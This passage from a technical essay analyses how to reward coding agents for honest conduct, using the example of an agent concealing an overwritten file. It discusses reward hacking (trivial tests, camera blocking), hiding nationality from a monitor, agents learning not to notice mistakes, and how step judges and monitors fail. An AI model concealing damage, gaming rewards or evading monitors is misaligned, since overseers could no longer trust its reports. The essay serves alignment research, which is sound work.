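Systematic effects on other tokens don't cancel out the way random ones do. An agent can knowingly conceal damage only if it has noticed it, so the steps that lead it to notice, such as checking which files it has changed, tend to occur in the episodes that the developer penalises.

Suppose that after overwriting a file the agent notices with probability $q$, and then discloses with probability $d$. The penalty applies only to knowing concealment, so the expected penalty is $0.2\,q(1-d)$. The agent can reduce it by disclosing more or by noticing less. If training adjusts the log-odds of each behaviour separately, the two pressures are

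$$\text{towards disclosing: } 0.2\,q\,d(1-d), \qquad \text{against noticing: } 0.2\,(1-d)\,q(1-q).$$

The pressure against noticing is $(1-q)/d$ times the pressure towards disclosure. For an agent that notices half of its mistakes ($q = 0.5$) and discloses one in twenty ($d = 0.05$), the pressure against noticing is ten times stronger. The two become equal once the agent discloses half the time, so it would help to establish disclosure by other means, such as example episodes, before adding the penalty.

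This simple model leaves out any benefit that checking has for the tests, which may be large in practice. But the effect can occur without any planning by the agent, because the check and the concealment are given the same advantage.

A developer could instead penalise any final report that omits the damage, whether or not the agent knew about it. This gives the agent a reason to look for damage, since it can avoid the penalty by reporting what it finds. The drawback is that a careful agent that misses an obscure side effect gets the same penalty as one that hides it. This unfairness may be acceptable in training if it keeps the agent checking for damage.

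Direct evidence of agents learning not to notice is hard to find. The closest is a precaution in *RUBAS* (2026), in which Loye, Su and colleagues trained agents with rewards for safety. They subtracted 0.6 from the score if the reasoning in the final response was empty, because a model might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. They don't report how often this happened without the penalty.

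### Judges and rubrics for whole episodes

Researchers have successfully trained agents with episode-end scores that include conduct, though in short episodes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MOSAIC, in which the agent plans, optionally writes a safety check, and then either acts or refuses the task by calling a tool that ends the episode. During training, the agent runs four times on each task, and GPT-4o compares the complete episodes in pairs and judges which is better. An episode gets 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score ranges from 0 to 3 before smaller adjustments for format and length.

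In one example, a user asked for a summary of recent research on sound-wave therapy. The episode in which the agent found and read a relevant file scored 2.5. An immediate refusal scored 2, and two answers from memory scored 1 and 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three models on about 2,000 tasks of at most 20 turns each and tested them on other benchmarks. The harm score and refusal rates below come from AgentHarm, which pairs malicious requests with similar harmless ones. The last column shows how often the agent followed malicious instructions inserted into the user's prompt.

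| Model | Harm score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Inserted instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

By the measures in this table, Phi-4 became less safe and much more willing to do harmless tasks. On a separate privacy benchmark, though, it leaked sensitive information less often (32% of episodes, down from 38%). It had been refusing nearly half of the harmless tasks, and the instructions told the judge to prefer helpfulness in borderline cases. Training on a score that combines several aims can improve one while making another worse, and which one improves depends partly on where the model starts.

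Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that graded each episode separately. The harm score was 0.14, compared with 0.09 for pairwise judging. The model refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87%, and followed 51% of the inserted instructions, compared with 42%. They argue that comparing episodes captures when an agent goes wrong, because a judge that grades episodes separately may give similar grades to an agent that refuses immediately and one that stops halfway through a harmful task.

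The comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate judge could grade episodes only as "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Two grades allow fewer distinctions than a score from 0 to 3, and when all four episodes get the same grade, the judgement has no effect on training. A judge that graded single episodes from 0 to 10 might have closed much of the gap. The ablation also covers only one model.

Pairwise judging can provide little training signal about rare choices. The four scores in a group always add up to 6, so if all four episodes conceal a mistake, the episodes tie on that point and training doesn't discourage concealment. If the choice between disclosing and concealing a mistake arises in one episode in ten, a group of four contains both disclosure and concealment 2.7% of the time when they are equally likely, and 0.5% of the time when one of them is rare. MOSAIC's training tasks avoid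 this problem because the dataset's designers wrote them to provoke decisions about safety.

Loye and colleagues used rubrics instead of comparisons. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria about the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its final response and its helpfulness. A judge checked whether the agent had refused, and ordinary code checked all the other criteria. The weighted total became a single score for the episode, and GRPO compared scores within groups of eight episodes.

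On Qwen3-8B, training with the rubric reduced the average risk over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simple rule that rewarded refusing harmful tasks and using approved tools on the others achieved 24.2%. Performance on ordinary tool use fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.5%. The rubric's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-14B (24.8% against 26.4% for the rule). On GLM-4.7-Flash, the rubric reduced the average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, while the simple rule ruined the model's ability to use tools.

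When Loye and colleagues removed the rubric's criteria for the final response, the safety score fell by 12 points. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised it by 6.2 points but made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. In one qualitative test, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files, while the one trained with the rubric asked for confirmation first.

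A rubric of this kind could easily cover the overwritten file, for instance by checking whether the final report mentions it. But Loye and colleagues limited conversations to four turns, and 2,000 of their 2,353 training tasks were harmful requests, so the agent usually faced the important decision almost immediately. Their results show that an agent trained with GRPO can learn conduct from a score for the whole episode when nearly every episode tests that conduct. Learning it from one step in 300 is much harder.

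### When success can't make up for a violation

If concealment subtracts 0.2 from the score, an agent can make up the loss by passing the tests. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this kind of trade-off in Craftax, a survival game. Their agents were small networks trained only on the game, not language models. In one task, killing a harmless creature for food counted as a violation, and the agent could farm instead. Without a penalty, agents killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes.

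They compared four training methods. The first imposed fixed penalties, in some versions ending the episode after a violation. The second added up the game reward and the penalty with various weights. The third adjusted the penalty automatically until the *average* number of violations met a limit, which is known as a Lagrangian constraint. The fourth used a non-compensatory utility, which judges each episode on its own totals:

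$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho\, v.$$

$R$ is the game reward, $v$ is the number of violations, $k$ is the number allowed and $\rho$ is a small penalty for each violation. The logistic function $\sigma$ acts as a gate that is close to 1 while $v$ is at most $k$ and close to 0 beyond that, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses nearly all of its reward for the episode.

On average return and average violations, the four methods did about equally well. They differed in how the violations were spread over episodes, as these agents with similar returns show:

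| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compensatory, one killing allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Only the non-compensatory agent stayed within its limit in effectively every episode, though the Lagrangian agent came close. The difference was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. In that task, the non-compensatory agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. That result is less reliable, since Singh and colleagues did only three training runs per setting and one collapsed.

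Applied to the coding agent, the same idea would count a passed test only if the agent had concealed nothing, much like the disqualification of corrupt successes discussed earlier. With the 0.2 penalty still applied, concealment always scores −0.2, while disclosure averages 0.5. By the earlier formula, this difference of 0.7 would be detectable at two standard errors after about two exposures of each option. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the requirement is still well below the earlier 50. Most of the improvement comes from the size of the penalty, since a flat penalty of 0.7 would need only about four exposures of each.

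The pressure against noticing also becomes 3.5 times stronger. Exposures are as rare as before, whereas Craftax agents faced temptation in nearly every episode and could learn from it many times. Although Singh and colleagues defined the utility on the episode's totals, they also gave the agent each change in it as it occurred instead of waiting until the end, so a violation that crossed the limit lowered the reward at that step.

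### The case for a single score

Scoring the whole episode once takes little compute. GRPO needs no critic, and a judge reads the episode's 150,000 tokens once. A judge that scored every step and reread the whole history each time would read about 22 million tokens, although caching could reduce the compute considerably.

A single score at the end can also take into account what happens after a decision. A judge that scores the episode at step 300 can check whether the agent reported the file in its final message, and can detect gradual drift that may not show in any single step.

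Averaging over enough episodes does find the signal, because the unwanted effects on unrelated tokens cancel, and the number of episodes required is not unreasonable. Loye and colleagues ran each of their 2,353 tasks eight times in each of three passes, which makes about 56,000 episodes. The 5,300 episodes required for an agent that rarely discloses are fewer than a tenth of that. But at 150,000 tokens each, they amount to nearly 800 million tokens, all to measure one choice in one kind of situation. If practice with overwritten files did not carry over to, say, misreported test results, the developer would have to repeat the process for those.

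The easiest way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to make the choice come up more often. If it came up in every episode, 100 episodes would be enough instead of the original 1,000. A developer could come close to this by starting episodes from saved states shortly before step 260.

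## A judge's reward for each step

A developer can also have a judge reward each step separately. Suppose the judge gives the agent's silence at step 260 a reward of −0.2, and training applies it to that step alone. Chance variation in the test results no longer obscures the penalty, and unrelated steps no longer share it. But the agent still rarely faces such a choice, and the judge has to give 300 verdicts per episode, almost all on steps where nothing is at stake, so even a small error rate produces many errors.

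### What the judge can see

Suppose at step 259 the agent lists the recently changed files, sees the user's file among them and realises what it did. At step 260 it runs the next test without mentioning this. A judge's assessment of these steps depends on how much of the episode it reads.

| Judge's view | Tokens | Evidence about the file |
|---|---|---|
| Step 260 alone | 500 | None, only a test command |
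| The last 20 steps | 10,000 | The file has changed recently |
| The history up to step 260 | 130,000 | The agent overwrote it at step 40 |
| The whole episode | 150,000 | The agent did or didn't report it by step 300 |

With either of the first two views, the judge may see identical text whether the agent or the user changed the file. Even a more capable judge would then have to give both cases the same score, so it would either miss the concealment or penalise an innocent agent. The agent might reveal the concealment by mentioning the earlier mistake in its reasoning, but a terse agent would not.

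*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the user's request, the whole history before the step and the proposed action. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded view of the earlier records, which takes less compute but could leave out step 40. For damage to files, a compromise that takes little compute is to have the harness give the judge a running list of every file the agent has changed, though this would not help with a broken promise or a forgotten instruction.

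A judge that reads the whole episode can check whether the agent reported the file later, but luck can also affect its verdict. If the episode shows that the user never missed the file, the judge may be more lenient about the agent's silence. Gu and colleagues use a stronger model to label complete episodes, then train the judge on those labels while giving it only the history up to each step.

The labels for a harmful episode mark the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which intervening would still prevent the harm. The judge gets +1 for letting the agent continue before the risk is visible and −1 for doing so afterwards. Asking for clarification gets +1 early on, but at the last step where the harm can be prevented, only stopping the agent gets +1. A developer could adapt this schedule to penalize an agent for not reporting the file,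 with a small penalty at step 260, when the agent could still report it, and the full penalty at step 300 if the final message omits it.

### Whether the reward flows back

In most reinforcement learning, a step's credit includes the rewards of all later steps:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a penalty at step 260 also applies to the 259 steps before it. These 260 steps contain 130,000 of the episode's 150,000 tokens, so the penalty is spread over nearly as many tokens as an episode-end score. With $\gamma = 0$, the penalty applies only to step 260.

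The choice also affects whether the agent learns not to notice its mistakes. If the penalty extends to earlier steps, it discourages the file listing at step 259, without which the agent would have had nothing to conceal. Confining the penalty to step 260 avoids this, though it still covers any reasoning at that step in which the agent notices the damage. However, the verdict at step 260 then can't discourage the overwriting at step 40, which needs its own verdict.

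Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, allow anything between these extremes. In their version of GRPO, step $k$ of a $K$-step episode receives the advantage

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O.$$

$A^I_l$ compares the reward at step $l$ with the rewards of other attempts at that step, and $A^O$ compares the final results. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later advantages count.

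They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with trivia questions that took two steps, a search and an answer. An agent rewarded only for the outcome stopped searching and answered no questions correctly, worse than the 5% and 16% that two versions of the model scored before training. An agent also rewarded for the search, but with all rewards added up at the end, answered 33% correctly. When the search rewards were applied at the search step, the agent answered 50% correctly. Comparing the last two results is more informative, because the kinds of reward were the same and the main difference was where they were applied.

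This version of GRPO can't scale to long episodes, because it needs $G^{K-1}$ episodes for $K$ steps and a group size of $G$. With two steps that is $G$, but with 300 steps and groups of eight it would be $8^{299}$. Wei and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, which doesn't have this problem. Rewards for each step, including those from a language-model judge, again worked best. TARL (Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning), which Zhang includes in his survey, also has a language model judge each turn of a tool-using agent. In these methods the judge assesses progress on the task, so they support rewarding each step but give little evidence about how well a judge would assess honesty.

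*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) criticises numerical step rewards as coarse because they often miss subtle errors in reasoning or tool use. A penalty at step 260 has a related weakness, because it applies to both the test command and the silence. The agent can learn which was wrong only from the contrast with other exposures.

### MONA

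Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the step-only approach into a safety method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired plan and at least two of the plan's steps are necessary but not sufficient alone. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose

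$$\operatorname*{argmax}_a \left[ r^I(h_t, a) + r^A(h_t, a) \right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained reward model or a judge. To implement this, the researchers cut each episode into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and apply an ordinary policy gradient.

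MONA optimises each step without looking further ahead, but the overseer can consider later consequences when approving it. The agent can therefore still learn the first step of a long plan if the overseer understands why that step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result and the approval. They also prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert could expect, the best MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

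The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward if the code passed them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

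In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher than this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

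The two methods used the same rewards in these two settings and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first step.

In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Episodes last up to 50 steps. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's calculation isn't an independent replication, and the MONA agent's approval came from a perfect model of the intended behaviour.

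A realistic overseer would be less reliable. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers, the best agent again never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent had probably learned too little to do the task or to cheat at it.

The approval must also be a prediction. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to cheat, by signaling nationality to the frozen model. A judge that reads the whole episode before scoring a step could cause the same problem, because its verdict would depend on what the action achieved.

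An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37", which Go experts at first took for a mistake and which a MONA agent would probably not have learned. A longer horizon, in which each step also gets credit for the next few rewards, tends to improve performance but allows more cheating. In 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the potential harm was still limited and developers could monitor for cheating instead.

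MONA also doesn't prevent wrongs that take only one step, such as the silence at step 260, which the judge still has to recognise and penalise. But MONA does remove a reason for silence. If disclosure lowers the pass rate from 70% to 63%, that loss reduces the reward at step 300, not at step 260. However, an overseer that considers only whether an action helps the task could still rate disclosure lower if it foresees that the user may stop the work. The overseer's instructions therefore need to cover honesty as well as usefulness.

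### Scale and reward shaping

If step 260 still receives credit from the test score, the penalty for silence has to exceed the 0.07 that disclosure takes off that score. The size of the penalty also depends on how the training code combines the rewards. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) standardises the episode rewards and the step rewards separately, then adds the resulting advantages with equal weight.

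Their step rewards vary smoothly, but a judge's verdicts on rare violations would not. Suppose the judge penalises one of the 2,400 steps in a group of eight 300-step episodes. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that step an advantage of −49, while passing or failing the tests gives about ±1. A false alarm would get the same −49, so a fixed scale is safer for rare verdicts.

Developers often want a step reward to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Potential-based reward shaping does this by giving each state a number $\Phi$, its potential, and rewarding each step with the change in potential. Without a discount, the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

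$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)\right] = \Phi(h_{T+1}) - \Phi(h_1).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, this total depends only on the starting point. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

A moral penalty, by contrast, is meant to make concealment score worse than disclosure. On the tests alone, an agent that stays silent scores as well as one that discloses, or slightly better. Suppose a developer wrote the penalty as a potential of −0.2 for every state after a concealment. An agent that concealed something at step 260 would lose 0.2 then and get it back at step 300, when the potential returns to zero, leaving its total reward for the episode unchanged. The developer therefore needs a penalty that the agent doesn't get back.

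Liu and colleagues derive their step rewards from judgements of whole episodes. They train a second model on pairs of better and worse episodes, then reward each action according to how much more probable this model makes it than the agent's previous version did:

$$r(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Under their assumptions, these rewards add up to the underlying preference between episodes, apart from a constant for each task, and leave the best policies unchanged. If the judge preferred honest episodes, the step rewards would in principle reflect that without the judge having to rate each step. But the second model would have to learn which one of 300 steps mattered from the same noisy comparisons that make episode-end scores inefficient.

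### Moral labels in text games

Researchers first tried judging the morality of single actions in text games. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventures with moral labels for the player's actions. The 2023 benchmark MACHIAVELLI contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes each scene as offering several actions, with labels for behavior such as deception, stealing, killing and gaining power.

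The designers of MACHIAVELLI used a classifier as an "artificial conscience" during training. It lowers the estimated value of any action it considers harmful:

$$Q'(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[f(h,a) > c].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for the action, $c$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Mujtaba and colleagues compared agents on ten of the games. An agent trained only for points committed 62% more violations than one that chose actions at random, while the agent with the artificial conscience committed 6% more. The artificial conscience lowered the average score only from 29.7 to 27.7 points, and it lowered deception from 42% above the random agent's level to 2% below it.

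This is the most direct evidence that penalties on single actions can improve conduct with a modest loss in performance, though the agents were small networks trained separately for each game. The games also lack most of the difficulties of step 260, since they present moral choices often, list the options, and describe much of the relevant situation in the scene. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their own classifiers on single scenes and actions, and these were right 88.8% of the time on average, but the equivalent input at step 260 would contain only a test command.

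### How accurate step judges are

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench to measure how well judges recognise unsafe tool calls before an agent executes them. Its evaluation set contains steps from three collections of agent episodes, and the judge sees the history up to each step. The table compares TS-Guard, the detector they trained, with GPT-4o. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures and counts, treating steps the annotators considered controversial as unsafe.

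| Collection | Unsafe steps | TS-Guard: caught / false alarms | GPT-4o: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 48% | 94% / 4% | 60% / 29% |
| AgentDojo | 29% | 89% / 7% | 100% / 62% |
| AgentHarm | 72% | 97% / 46% | 96% / 78% |

TS-Guard did best on ASB, which also supplied some of its training data, although from other domains. On AgentHarm it flagged nearly half of the safe steps. The benchmark covers harmful requests, malicious instructions inserted by third parties and risky tool calls, but it doesn't test whether a judge can recognise an agent concealing its own mistake.

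Gu and colleagues evaluated their detector, StepSafe, on five safety benchmarks. They report Youden's J, the share of unsafe cases that a detector catches minus the share of safe cases that it flags. A perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 0. StepSafe scored 53.0, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open detector. For example, a detector that catches 63% of the unsafe cases and flags 10% of the safe ones would score 53.

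### Three false flags an episode

Suppose a judge is much better than any of these. It catches every concealment and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent steps. An agent that discloses half the time conceals something in one episode in twenty, or 0.05 times per episode. Among 300 steps, the judge raises about three false alarms, so the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 3} = 1.6\%.$$

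About 60 of every 61 flags are wrong because only one step in 6,000 is unsafe here. On AgentDojo, 29% of the steps were unsafe, so most of TS-Guard's flags were right.

If the judge's errors are random, they harm training less than the 1.6% figure suggests. The training signal at step 260 depends on how much more often the judge flags silence than disclosure, which is Youden's J for that choice. If the judge flags 63% of silences and 10% of disclosures, J is 0.53, and with a penalty of 0.2, silence scores $0.2 \times 0.53 = 0.106$ lower than disclosure on average. If the verdict is the only reward at that step, this difference reaches two standard errors after about five exposures of each option, compared with 50 for the episode-end score. The formula is only approximate with so few exposures, but the reduction is large. Random false alarms elsewhere add noise to other steps and eventually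 cancel out.

A judge's systematic errors don't cancel out. For example, a judge might flag the message "I overwrote your file" because it mentions damage. If it flagged disclosing the damage as often as staying silent about it, the agent would learn no preference between the two. If it flagged disclosure more often, the agent would learn to conceal the damage.

If penalties flow back to earlier steps, even random false alarms give the agent an unwanted incentive to finish sooner. With a 1% false alarm rate and a penalty of 0.2 per flag, each additional step lowers the reward by 0.002 on average. An agent that finishes 100 steps sooner avoids an average penalty of 0.2, as much as it would gain by disclosing one mistake, and it might do so by checking its work less. Applying each penalty only to the flagged step removes this incentive.

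### Fewer false alarms

The table below uses illustrative error rates to show what several remedies might achieve. The stricter threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% but misses 30% of violations. A second judge clears 95% of the first judge's false alarms and confirms 90% of its correct flags. A screen selects ten steps per episode for judging, and these include 80% of violations.

| Method | Judge calls per episode | False flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
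|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every step | 300 | 3.0 | 0.050 | 1.6% |
| Stricter threshold | 300 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 10% |
| Second judge for flagged steps | 303 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 23% |
| Judge only screened steps | 10 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 29% |
| Screen and second judge | About 10 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 88% |

A second judge adds few calls, but the figures depend on the two judges making independent errors. Two copies of the same model with similar instructions would often make the same mistake. It would be better to give the second judge different evidence, such as the full history when the first has seen only a summary.

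Screening saves the most computation. For a group of eight episodes, it reduces 2,400 judge calls to 80. Ordinary code could do the screening by selecting writes outside the project, deletions, claims about finished work and the final message. An agent's failure to report something is hard to screen for, though, because the step shows only what the agent did instead. The screen would have to select step 260 based on the file listing just before it, which shows a change the agent hasn't reported.

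Gu and colleagues reduce false alarms by having the detector write a rule when it repeatedly flags similar safe steps, explaining why those steps are harmless. The researchers keep the rule only if it marks as safe at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of a sample of similar real violations. They also give safe steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight in training, because routine steps would otherwise dominate. This helps the detector learn about rare violations, but it may also make it flag too many safe steps when only one step in 6,000 is a violation.

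Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. TS-Bench has 3,774 safe steps for evaluation, and even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.1%. A developer would need about 30,000 safe steps without a false alarm to establish a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. Zhang recommends checking judges against actual continuations of the episode. That works for predictions of task success, but developers have to check verdicts on honesty against careful human labels.

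### Gaming a judge of every step

One objection to step rewards is that 300 verdicts per episode give an agent 300 chances to learn what gets past the judge. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent learns to compress the malicious code it sends so that a scanner won't recognise it. The scanner then reports fewer problems, although the agent is no safer.

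Their loan experiment seems to support this, since the ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of that penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. So the monitor's penalty probably didn't teach it to hide the information. The incentive to use nationality came from the reward for the loan decision, which was also credited to the summary.

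Keeping each reward at its own step partly answers the objection. The MONA agent faced the same monitor but didn't learn the trick, because a biased summary earned it no reward at that step. An agent can still learn to write a single step that pleases or misleads the judge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these one-step tricks are often easier to detect, provided the steps are short enough for the overseer to evaluate.

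### Harm spread over innocent steps

Judging steps separately can also miss gradual drift, such as edits that slowly spread outside the task, because each edit may look too minor to penalise on its own.

A judge that reads the history can assess each step in light of the earlier ones. It can flag an agent for editing a twentieth unrelated file even if the first such edit didn't justify a flag, and Gu and colleagues' labels for when a risk becomes visible train a detector to make this kind of judgement. The penalty then falls on the step that triggers the flag. Unless earlier steps share the penalty, training never discourages the 19 edits that led to the flag, but applying the full penalty to every earlier step also discourages the useful work in between.

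MONA offers a different defence when the steps form a plan to earn a later reward, because it prevents that reward from reinforcing the earlier steps. It worked in the loan experiment even though the monitor found almost nothing wrong with the summaries. But an agent that drifts because it has forgotten its instructions isn't pursuing a later reward, so MONA won't stop it. To discourage this drift without penalising the whole episode, the reward would have to cover the stretch of steps over which it happened.

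## Rewards for segments of an episode

A *segment* is a run of consecutive steps that share one reward. For example, if an agent's edits drift outside its task from step 60 to step 120 of a 300-step episode, a judge can give those 61 steps one shared penalty without penalising the other 239. To divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments, a developer chooses boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = H$, and segment $k$ contains steps $t_{k-1}+1$ to $t_k$. Using one segment is equivalent to giving an episode-end score, and using $H$ segments is equivalent to giving step rewards.

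### Where to cut

The simplest way to divide an episode into segments is at fixed intervals. A developer can also start a new segment when the task reaches a milestone or the agent moves to a different subtask, or can define a segment around a single event, such as the steps from when the agent discovers a problem to when it acts on it.

Suppose that in the example of the overwritten file, half the tests start passing at step 180 and the rest at step 290. From step 251 to step 275 the agent tidies up temporary files, which is why it lists the recently changed files at step 259. It does not mention the user's file at step 260 or later. Each way of cutting the episode gives the judge a different segment to read.

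| Cut | Segment containing step 260 | Tokens | Evidence about the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 steps | 241–270 | 15,000 | The listing and the silence |
| At milestones | 181–290 | 55,000 | The listing, the silence and the next 30 steps |
| At changes of subtask | 251–275 | 12,500 | The listing and the silence |
| From discovery to action | 259–300 | 21,000 | The listing, the silence and the final message |

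None of these segments includes step 40, so the judge still needs a record of which files the agent has changed. Only the last segment shows whether the agent eventually reported the damage. A judge scoring any other segment could penalise an agent that was waiting to report it in its final message.

A boundary can also separate the choice from evidence close to it. If the developer cuts every 37 steps, a boundary falls between steps 259 and 260. The segment before it ends with a file listing that the agent has had no chance to act on, and the segment after it begins with a test command that has no obvious fault. A judge would probably pass both. With 30-step segments and an arbitrary starting point, a boundary falls between two neighbouring steps one time in 30. If the evidence comes ten steps before the choice, a boundary separates them one time in three. Overlapping segments solve this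 for short gaps but not for the 220 steps between the overwriting and the silence.

Starting each segment at a discovery and ending it at the action that responds to it avoids the problem, but requires a way to detect discoveries. For damaged files, ordinary code could open a segment whenever a listing shows a file outside the project that the agent has written to. The code has to open the segment whether or not the agent then discloses the damage, because otherwise only concealment would be judged. The segment is two steps long if the agent discloses at step 260, but runs to the end of the episode if the agent stays silent, because no action closes it.

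The judge can read different steps from the ones that receive the reward. For example, a judge could read step 40 and steps 259 to 300 while the penalty applies only to step 260. The penalty then excludes the listing at step 259, which the developer wants the agent to keep making, and the 40 mostly unrelated steps that follow the choice.

### What theory says about the number of segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, calculated how much a learner gains from more frequent feedback. In their model, each step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the learner gets feedback on each of $m$ equal segments. With *sum feedback*, it receives the total reward of the segment plus some random noise. With *binary feedback*, it receives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the probability of a thumbs-up is

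$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $x$ is the segment's total reward. The learner uses this feedback to estimate the reward of each action in each state, then plans accordingly. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses over all episodes compared with the best policy.

With binary feedback, the upper bound on regret for their algorithm contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than this factor in the worst case. For a 300-step episode ($H = 300$) with $r_{\max} = 0.1$, the factor falls quickly as the number of segments, $m$, increases. The last two columns of this table compare a segment in which every step earns 0.1 with one in which a single step earns −0.1 instead.

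| Segments | Steps in each | Factor | Thumbs-up if all steps are good | Thumbs-up with one bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3.3 million | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 30 | 4.5 | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| 30 | 10 | 1.6 | 73.1% | 69.0% |

The reason is that $\sigma$ is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. A good 300-step episode has a total reward of 30, and one bad step lowers this to 29.8. Both totals lie on the flat part, so their probabilities of a thumbs-up differ by about 2 in 100 trillion. The learner gets a thumbs-up either way and learns nothing about the bad step. A good 10-step segment has a total reward of only 1, so one bad step lowers the probability of a thumbs-up by four percentage points.

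Cutting the episode into more segments helps only up to a point, because the lower bound also contains a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. In this example, the product of the two factors is smallest at about 30 segments.

With sum feedback, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give the learner more observations, but each one covers fewer steps. The learner needs to estimate the expected total for an episode, and the two effects cancel because thirty noisy subtotals add up to the same noisy total it would have received at the end.

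Du and colleagues tested both results in small simulated environments with 100-step episodes and $r_{\max} = 0.5$. With binary feedback, regret fell rapidly as they increased the number of segments from 1 to 100. With sum feedback, it stayed almost constant but fell slightly when the segments were very short.

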